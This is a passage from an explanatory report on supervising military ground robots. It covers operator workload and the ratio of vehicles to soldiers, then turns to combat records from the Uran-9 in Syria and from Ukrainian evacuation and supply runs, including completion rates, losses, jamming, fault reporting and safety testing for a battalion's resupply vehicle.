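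Task-level commands reduce the time an operator must spend on each vehicle. In IMPACT, a system developed by the US Air Force, the operator chooses a "play", as a sports coach would, and software assigns vehicles and plans the details. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* explains that the operator can change any part of a play at any time, and the system reassigns vehicles to suit. The paper describes this for normal conditions, not for jamming or drone attacks. By the fan-out formula, cutting interaction time from 20 seconds to 10 raises the number of vehicles one operator can supervise from four to seven. This holds only if the operator can grasp a vehicle's situation in 10 seconds after ignoring it for a minute.

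Spoken or typed commands might be quicker still. On 27 August 2026 the Army Research Laboratory showed technology that lets soldiers direct air and ground robots in ordinary language and share maps that label objects, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*. One aim was to reduce workload, but the article gives no measurements. Ordinary language is also ambiguous. If the operator tells a vehicle to "wait by the trees" and there are two clumps, the vehicle should show its choice on the map before it moves.

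A common controller puts the stop command, the map and the alerts in the same place for every vehicle, which should shorten training and make switching between vehicles quicker. According to Defense Daily's *AV Tapped As Lead Software Integrator For Army’s Human-Machine Integrated Formation Effort*, AeroVironment, an American drone maker, says the Army has chosen its Kinesis software to plan missions and command vehicles in formations of soldiers and robots. One fault in shared software could leave an operator unable to control any vehicle, so each still needs its own fallback. Identical screens can also make different vehicles seem alike, so the controller has to show clearly any difference in what they do when they lose their link.

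Showing soldiers how the software fails is the most direct way to correct misplaced trust. Before a soldier supervises a live run, instructors could show 20 recordings and ask the soldier to predict each result. In some of them, the software would miss a dummy in wet grass under a low sun. This would teach the soldier when to be suspicious, which a general warning that the software is imperfect can't do. In an article that Military Times discusses, the retired soldiers Dave Rowland and Brian Hester want brigades to train with meaningful numbers of autonomous systems at their home bases and find the failures before they go to the large training centres.

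Crews can also learn from reviewing how they talked. At Fort Carson, Brewer and colleagues analysed transcripts of four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", usually made up 6 to 8 percent of what the crews said, but only about 4 percent in the lowest-scoring run. Telling each other what they see may help crews shoot better, or crews who can find the target may simply have more to describe. Four runs are too few to tell which.

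A dedicated operator only supervises vehicles, while a shared operator also has another job, such as leading a squad. Using a dedicated operator takes a soldier away from other work, but that operator is available when several vehicles stop at once. The U.S. Army's *Human-Machine Integration* describes an experimental robotics platoon of 18 infantry soldiers, a number it treats as the minimum for an effective unit. A shared operator may be enough for one slow vehicle that can safely stand still until somebody has time for it. The battalion needs a dedicated operator on the resupply track, where the safety argument relies on somebody watching.

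### Can one soldier command many vehicles?

Rowland and Hester argue that a brigade can't use autonomous vehicles in large numbers if each one needs a soldier to control it continuously. They expect soldiers to move from operating single systems to supervising several, and eventually to commanding whole autonomous formations. Their argument about labour is sound, and Ukraine's need for roughly one operator per vehicle supports it. The argument explains why armies want one soldier to command many vehicles, but it isn't evidence that one soldier can do so.

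The strongest demonstration so far is DARPA's four-vehicle run at Fort Knox in October 2026. Three vehicles waited while one scouted, so the operator had little need to follow four moving vehicles at once. Tom's Hardware reports no measurement of the operator's workload and mentions no jamming of the links or attack on the operator.

"Command" can mean assigning tasks to vehicles or watching them closely enough to stop any of them before it hits someone. One soldier can give ten vehicles their destinations in a few minutes but cannot watch all ten that closely. One soldier could therefore safely command many vehicles only where the software needs no human backup to protect people or where there are no people to protect, and the battalion's track meets neither condition.

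The battalion can still manage with far fewer operators than vehicles, because a vehicle needs supervision only while it moves. Its 20 vehicles each make four 17-minute trips a day, or about 23 hours of driving in total. Spread over 10 hours of daylight, that means two or three vehicles are moving at a time. Three operators could each watch one vehicle, and three more could relieve them before their attention fades. Six soldiers for 20 vehicles would be a large saving, though loading, teleoperation at the ends of each trip and delays would add to the workload.

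If the battalion later wants each operator to watch two moving vehicles, testers can repeat the trials with prone dummies and compare the results. They should include runs in which both vehicles need help at once while the operator has a radio call to answer. If operators stop in time for fewer dummies with two vehicles than with one, the team has to enter the higher risk in the hazard log, and the official who accepted the old risk has to decide whether to accept the new one.

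## What happens in combat

The battalion's plan to run 20 vehicles with six operators assumes that links mostly hold, that the track stays usable and that most trips succeed. Engineers can check such assumptions against combat records from Syria and Ukraine. Those records are rarely kept for safety engineers, so it matters who counted, what they counted and which failures they left out. All figures for the resupply vehicle are illustrative.

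### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is a 12-ton Russian UGV that looks like a small tank. Operators remotely drive it and fire its cannon, machine gun and anti-tank missiles. Russia tried it out in Syria. In April 2018, Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian Defence Ministry institute, told a conference in St Petersburg that it could not perform its assigned tasks.

Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* gives the clearest summary of his findings. The blog btvtinfo (2019) adds details from a translated page of the report:

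| Part | What Anisimov reported |
|---|---|
| Control link | Average range of 300 to 500 metres among low buildings; 17 losses of up to a minute and 2 of up to an hour and a half |
| Running gear | Unreliable rollers and suspension springs, which needed frequent repair |
| Cannon | Six delays and one failure |
| Missiles | Eight faults in the launch circuits |
| Sights | Two failures of the thermal sight; no target identified beyond 2 kilometres; many false signals |
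| Aiming | The vehicle had to stop before firing, because nothing steadied its weapons and sights |

Later articles mostly repeat these findings, so they add little confirmation. But Anisimov worked for the ministry that owned the vehicle and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

The National Interest's *Russia's Uran-9 Unmanned Ground Vehicle Is in Trouble* puts the expected control range at about 2,800 metres, but in Syria operators had to stay within 500 metres, which may have left them nearly as exposed as the infantry the vehicle was supposed to protect. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2019) attributes the problem to a link that carried too little data to run the vehicle, its sensors and its weapons together. Testers could easily miss that fault if they checked driving, sensors and weapons one at a time.

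Defence Blog and btvtinfo don't give the number of missions or hours, so the 19 link losses can't be converted into a rate. The battalion's vehicle waits one minute after losing its link before it reverses towards its last point of contact, so it would have stood still through the 17 short losses and reversed during the two long ones. The Uran-9 may not have been able to reverse on its own. Overt Defense's *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* (2019) describes a leaked report in which the British company BAE Systems found that the vehicle could do little on its own without a signal.

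A Russian industry source disputed the criticism, telling Jane's that the vehicle had performed well in Syria, according to C4Defence's *Russia's Uran-9 to be upgraded*. The source also said that engineers were working on the control link's range, response time and data capacity, the weaknesses that Anisimov and StrategyPage describe. They also added 12 thermobaric rockets, which are little use if the operator loses contact with the vehicle. C4Defence mentions no change to the suspension or the unsteady sights.

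### The Bizon evacuation

The best-documented Ukrainian journey is the evacuation by a Bizon UGV near Pokrovsk in March 2026. The wounded man had held a position for about six weeks when he stepped on a mine and lost a foot. His comrades gave him first aid and got him to a dugout. The commander of the 25th Airborne Brigade decided that only people on foot or a UGV could reach him. Levytska (2026), in *Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated*, tells the rest in the words of the commander and the crew:

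1. The Bizon drove about 12 kilometres over heavily mined ground, and soldiers loaded the man into its capsule.
2. About halfway along the route, the crew got a message to hide the vehicle because there were many drones in the sky. Nets beside the road made it hard to turn into the forest, so the crew stopped on the road.
3. A small explosive drone hit the vehicle where it stood.
4. For 10 to 15 minutes there was no contact. The commander reported that he had probably lost the vehicle and the man, and wanted to send up a drone to look.
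5. About five minutes later the man called. He said he didn't have "any new holes".

He had jumped out and made his own way to a position of the neighbouring 68th Brigade, according to ArmyInform's *Paratroopers rescued a severely wounded comrade near Pokrovsk* (2026). Neither account gives the distance he covered on his injured leg. Other soldiers then took him to a medical station, with tangled netting causing further trouble on the way.

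The UGV therefore carried him only part of the way back. He survived the rest because he was conscious, could get out of the capsule, and had friendly troops within reach. An unconscious man would have stayed in a damaged vehicle on an open road while his commander tried to work out what had happened. Because a casualty may be unable to rescue himself, designers can make the capsule open from both sides and give it a radio that works when the vehicle's own link fails.

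The crew also had nowhere to hide when they needed to. The resupply vehicle's route survey records slopes, fords and grass, but not cover. A survey for combat should mark places where the vehicle can leave the track, and somebody should recheck them whenever engineers put up nets or dig ditches.

In another evacuation, in December 2025, a crew from Ukraine's First Medical Battalion had a wounded man aboard its vehicle when it spotted a drone and decided to drive on as fast as possible. The drone hit the vehicle after four kilometres, but the armoured capsule protected the man, and again a neighbouring unit completed the evacuation (Ukrainska Pravda, *First Medical Battalion releases footage showing how armoured capsule saved defender*, 2025). In a third, an operator with two wounded men aboard hid his vehicle under trees until the danger had passed (ArmyInform, *Blind evacuation*, 2025).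 The only crew that found cover was also the only one that avoided a hit, but three journeys are too few to show whether it is better to stop or drive on.

### The surrender to robots

On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its aerial drones and ground robots (Hubina, 2025, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*). According to the brigade, aerial drones and UGVs carrying explosives first attacked the Russian fortifications, and the soldiers in a wrecked dugout gave up as another UGV approached. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that they wrote their surrender on a piece of cardboard, which the Ukrainians read through a drone's camera. Two survivors then followed aerial drones to the Ukrainian lines.

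Almost all of this information comes from the brigade itself. Gwara Media's *Ukrainian brigade conducts assault operation, takes Russian troops prisoner* traces it to a Facebook post that gave no date for the attack. The brigade also supplied the video and the photograph of the prisoners. It claimed to have used no infantry, but Ukrainian soldiers did enter the position after the Russians surrendered, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*.

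The claim to be first is also uncertain. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* identifies a later event as the first, the surrender of three soldiers to a UGV near Lyman in January. For an engineer, which came first matters much less than how many attacks failed. A source in the unit behind the July assault told Agence France-Presse in April 2026 that the unit had carried out more than 100 robot attacks, but gave no success rate (South China Morning Post, *Ukraine unit says it has launched over 100 robot attacks*). In a much larger attempt in late 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed UGVs towards Russian lines without soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

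If the brigade's account is right, the prisoners are alive because someone watching a drone feed noticed a piece of cardboard and held back a vehicle full of explosives. A vehicle controlled by software trained only to recognise dugouts would have driven on. A team that gives an armed vehicle more autonomy should therefore test it with people who surrender in unusual ways and check that an operator can still stop the attack in its last few metres.

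### How often the vehicles get through

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) that ground vehicles had completed more than 100,000 supply and evacuation missions in 2026 by August, and that units record them all in Delta, the country's battle-management system. The count leaves out failures. Bidochko notes that crews also plan their missions in Delta, so the ministry could probably compare planned trips with completed ones, but it does not appear to have published the comparison.

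One rescue shows how much a completion rate depends on who is counting. A soldier spent 33 days badly wounded in a village under Russian control before a UGV brought him out. The First Medical Battalion counted six failed attempts and a success on the seventh, according to Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory*, and the President of Ukraine repeated that count in an evening address. ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) counts eight attempts by the man's brigade and further failures after the medical battalion joined in. Both accounts give a 64-kilometre route and a time of 5 hours 58 minutes, so they almost certainly describe the same rescue. The success rate was 14 percent by the first count and 9 percent by the second, and a tally of completed missions would leave out the failures altogether.

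Individual soldiers give very different figures. In Small Wars Journal, an operator said his team had lost two UGVs in its last 60 missions, one to operator error and one to a drone. A Ukrainian officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions Russian drones and rough ground stop vehicles from arriving four times out of five. Another soldier there described a single TerMIT that made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move. Artan, a special unit of Ukrainian military intelligence, published its totals for the summer of 2026, but LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* notes that it did not say how many vehicles or journeys they covered.

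| Who counted | What they counted | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Ministry | Supply and evacuation missions in 2026 | More than 100,000 by August | Failed trips and lost vehicles |
| Artan | One summer's work | 4,258 km, 45 people rescued, 41 tonnes delivered | Vehicles, journeys and losses |
| One operator | Vehicles lost | 2 in 60 missions | Trips that failed although the vehicle survived |
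| One officer | Trips that fail in some conditions | 4 in 5 | Which conditions, and how many trips |
| One soldier | Trips by a single vehicle | 18 in a month | Vehicles that did worse |
| One brigade, through the maker Tencore | Vehicles lost | 2 to 5 a day | Trips made and size of the fleet |

The figures may all be accurate. A vehicle that turns back at a flooded crater has failed its mission but is not a loss, and a quiet sector is much safer than a road patrolled by drones. Sixty missions is also a small sample. By the method testers use for trials, 2 losses in 60 missions are consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 1 in 10.

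If the battalion loses a vehicle on 1 trip in 30, each vehicle has about a 54 percent chance of surviving 18 trips, so the 1,000-trip service life in the first draft of the hazard log was far too long. The plan for operators also fails in conditions like the officer's, because only 16 of the battalion's 80 daily trips would reach their destination and the operators would spend much of their time on stuck vehicles.

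Lifetimes measured in hours are harder to use. Most UGVs last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy destroys them, according to a passage on armed vehicles in Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields*. This figure combines vehicles that only need charging with those that have been destroyed. The armed UGV in the Atlantic Council's report of a 45-day mission had maintenance every 48 hours, so its battery may have been no better than the others'.

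The only regular count of Russian UGV losses comes from Ukraine. The Ukrainian General Staff first published it on 3 May 2026, with a total of 1,306 since 2022, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger*. Vivdych reports a total of 3,213 in November, which means an average of about nine losses a day since the first count. Ukraine says these losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs again. Without knowing how many trips Russian UGVs make, nobody can tell whether they are more likely to be lost than Ukrainian ones or are simply more numerous than before.

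The recorded cause of a vehicle's loss may be wrong. When a crew loses contact with a vehicle, it has to guess why, as the Bizon's commander did. If nobody recovers the wreck, a loose cable may be recorded as a drone strike. Bidochko lists mines, drones, small-arms fire, broken communications and difficult terrain as frequent causes, but doesn't give the share of losses due to each, which an engineer would need to decide between more armour and a better antenna.

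### How crews keep watch

Ukrainian operators often supplement the UGV's own camera with video from a drone overhead. During one evacuation, the two wounded men aboard tried to sit up and blocked the vehicle's camera, so at times the operator steered by the drone's video alone. A trial with sandbags in the cargo bed would not have revealed this problem. The operator also had to get the men over a bombed bridge on which only the middle was passable.

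The drone needs a pilot, and UGV operators have to stay in frequent contact with drone crews, according to Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026). If the battalion wanted a drone above every moving vehicle, with the same relief cover for pilots as for operators, it would need six pilots in addition to its six operators.

Crews also run several communication links at once. The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine* describes units combining local wireless networks, Starlink and mobile-phone networks so that the failure of one does not leave a casualty exposed to drones. Extra links help most against faults that affect only one of them, but an explosion that breaks the vehicle's computer or battery cuts them all.

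Crews vary widely in how carefully they plan their routes. Before one rescue of three soldiers in spring 2025, a team spent five days gathering information and planning with the brigades involved, and kept changing the route as the situation changed (Euromaidan Press, *Ukrainian ground drone rescues three wounded soldiers stranded for month*, 2025). But the commander of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion said he had seen operators supply troops along the same route for half a year, as if inviting drones to attack (Euromaidan Press, *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*).

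His complaint points to a conflict in the battalion's safety argument, which depends on a single surveyed track. The more often the vehicle uses that track, the better both the engineers and the enemy's drone pilots know it. The battalion could survey three or four tracks and alternate among them, but the engineers would then have to measure the fords and grass on each one.

The daylight limit has a similar problem. Ukrainian units often run their vehicles at night to make them harder to detect, according to the Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield*. A battalion approved only for daylight driving would have to choose between breaking its limits and driving when drones can most easily spot its vehicles. It should gather the evidence needed for night approval before it deploys.

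Lyuba Shipovich, who heads a non-profit that supports the military, told Small Wars Journal that units also use artillery and drones to distract the enemy during evacuations. This support makes the vehicles' record look better than it would if they operated alone. When a UGV breaks down, soldiers may go and fetch it. Litnarovych reports in *Ukrainian Soldiers Show Evacuation of Their “Wounded” Robot Comrade From the Frontline* that the Bizon's brigade has published footage of such recoveries. Examining a recovered vehicle can reveal what went wrong, but to collect it, soldiers have to enter the ground that the UGV was meant to cross for them.

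### Jamming, and what autonomy adds

Jamming often looks to an operator like any other broken link. The picture freezes or disappears, and the vehicle is left in a crater or on an open road. Since mid-2026, Russian jammers have flooded the satellite frequencies that Starlink terminals use, according to Bidochko. Their main targets are drones far behind the front, but UGVs on the same connection are affected too. Even without jamming, Starlink often can't carry continuous video from an armed UGV. A crew that tests its link in a quiet area with one vehicle may therefore overestimate how well it will work in combat.

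Losing a link can also bring soldiers back into danger. After Russian forces lost access to Starlink, soldiers had to walk with many of their UGVs and steer them with handheld controls, according to Ukrainian accounts in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink*.

A small aerial drone can fly itself to a waypoint, wait in the air and reconnect after a short interruption, according to Defense One. Ground vehicles need constant attention. More autonomy should help, but John Hardie, an analyst at the Foundation for the Defense of Democracies in Washington, told reporters in February 2026 that Ukraine had experimented with self-driving UGVs and that he didn't think they were reliable yet.

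Route following has had more success, within narrow limits. According to Bidochko, UGVs do best on repeatable jobs with known routes. Following a set path relieves the operator of some steering until a new obstacle, such as a crater, blocks the way. Bidochko lists the ability to continue or return after losing the link among current development priorities, which suggests that most vehicles can't yet do it dependably. No Ukrainian unit appears to have published how many trips its vehicles completed on their own after losing contact, so the main argument for this function is still that crews badly need it.

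Simple automatic functions can fail too. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that on some UGVs, particularly foreign ones, driving could set off the safety cutoff. This is a nuisance on a test range, but at the front it can strand the vehicle where drones can attack it. A crew that loses a vehicle this way may disconnect the cutoff on the next one. Testers should therefore treat a false emergency stop as a safety failure and measure how often it happens on rough ground with a full load.

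### Harm to soldiers and civilians

Most of the publicly reported harm comes from the enemy, often while a vehicle is carrying someone or after it has failed. In August 2026 a Russian drone disabled a UGV sent to collect two wounded soldiers. Their company commander then drove into the danger zone in an unarmoured pickup to fetch them (Euromaidan Press, *A Russian drone knocked out an evacuation robot*). A commander who plans an evacuation by UGV should decide beforehand who will collect the wounded if it fails, and count the danger to the rescuers as part of the mission's risk.

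Public accounts contain very little about UGVs running over or crushing friendly soldiers, the hazard that has taken up most of the battalion's effort. The hazard could still be real. At the hazard log's rate of one death in 200,000 trips, 100,000 missions would cause an average of 0.5 deaths, with a 61 percent chance of none. Most Ukrainian vehicles also have a person steering them, so their record provides little evidence about software that has to recognise a man in the grass. And a unit that did injure one of its own soldiers would have little reason to publicise it.

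Civilians also come close to the vehicles. Developments Today's *Ukraine Is Scaling Ground Robots From Battlefield Logistics to Civilian Rescue* reports that a UGV carried a 77-year-old civilian out of the area near Lyman when ordinary evacuation was too dangerous. The 7th Air Assault Corps' *Under the Watch of Enemy FPV Drones* (2026) describes how soldiers put a woman's belongings on a UGV near Pokrovsk in May 2026 and she walked several kilometres. Both civilians got out, but the battalion's limits allow no passengers and no civilians on the track. Its vehicle also reverses after losing its link, which would surprise anyone walking behind it. If the battalion may have to evacuate a village, it should test for that and brief the people it moves.

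### Reporting faults and changing the vehicle

In Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil*, Nazar, who commands a UGV unit, says that many models do well in trials and then fail at the front, where electronics overheat, weak parts break and wet black soil clogs the running gear. He serves in the same battalion as the commander who complained about repeated routes, so their accounts are not fully independent, but soldiers from other units describe similar trouble. One cause is the length of missions. The TerMIT's trips averaged almost five hours each, which gives electronics much more time to heat up than a 30-minute trial does.

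A technology officer in Ukraine's Azov Corps told Euromaidan Press that units have to modify "basically every one" of their ground vehicles before use. Many arrive without a Starlink terminal, night vision or a thermal camera. The 93rd Brigade fits its own standard control board to all its models and tries to keep to ten models it trusts. Soldiers have also reported antennas that shake loose, and radio controls that fail when a friendly drone flies nearby, a fault that would never appear in a test of the vehicle alone.

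Units often report faults straight to the maker, which can be fast. Ukrainian Unmanned Systems, which builds a heavy carrier called the Ravlyk, replaces wheels at its own expense so that crews wait a week for the repair instead of a month. Its financial director said that buying a spare battery through official channels was harder than buying a whole new vehicle. But one maker may fix a fault that crews of another maker's similar vehicle have yet to discover. The Defence Ministry has said it is developing a centre for UGVs that would give manufacturers a single point of contact. The centre could pass fault reports between manufacturers if units tell it about failures as well as successes.

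Modifying vehicles quickly also leaves less evidence that they are safe. The battalion's safety release covers one hardware configuration and one software version, and a crew that adds a control board, a camera mast and a satellite terminal has changed the hardware and perhaps the software. The mast raises the centre of gravity, and the new board may delay a stop order. The battalion could let crews make changes from an agreed list, such as extra lights or mud guards, and require a short set of repeat tests for anything that affects braking, steering, the radio or the sensors. Under fire, a crew may still have to make the change first and report it afterwards.

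To learn from its losses, a battalion has to log every trip. Suppose it sends vehicles on 100 trips in its first month at the front. Seventy deliver their loads, 15 turn back, 10 end with a stranded vehicle that a recovery team has to fetch, and 5 end with the vehicle lost. If the battalion counted only the 70 successes, it would miss that it loses a vehicle every 20 trips and sends people out to recover one every 10. If the log also includes the software version, the crew's modifications, each loss of link and each stop near a person, engineers can find out whether the ten stranded vehicles had the same fault.
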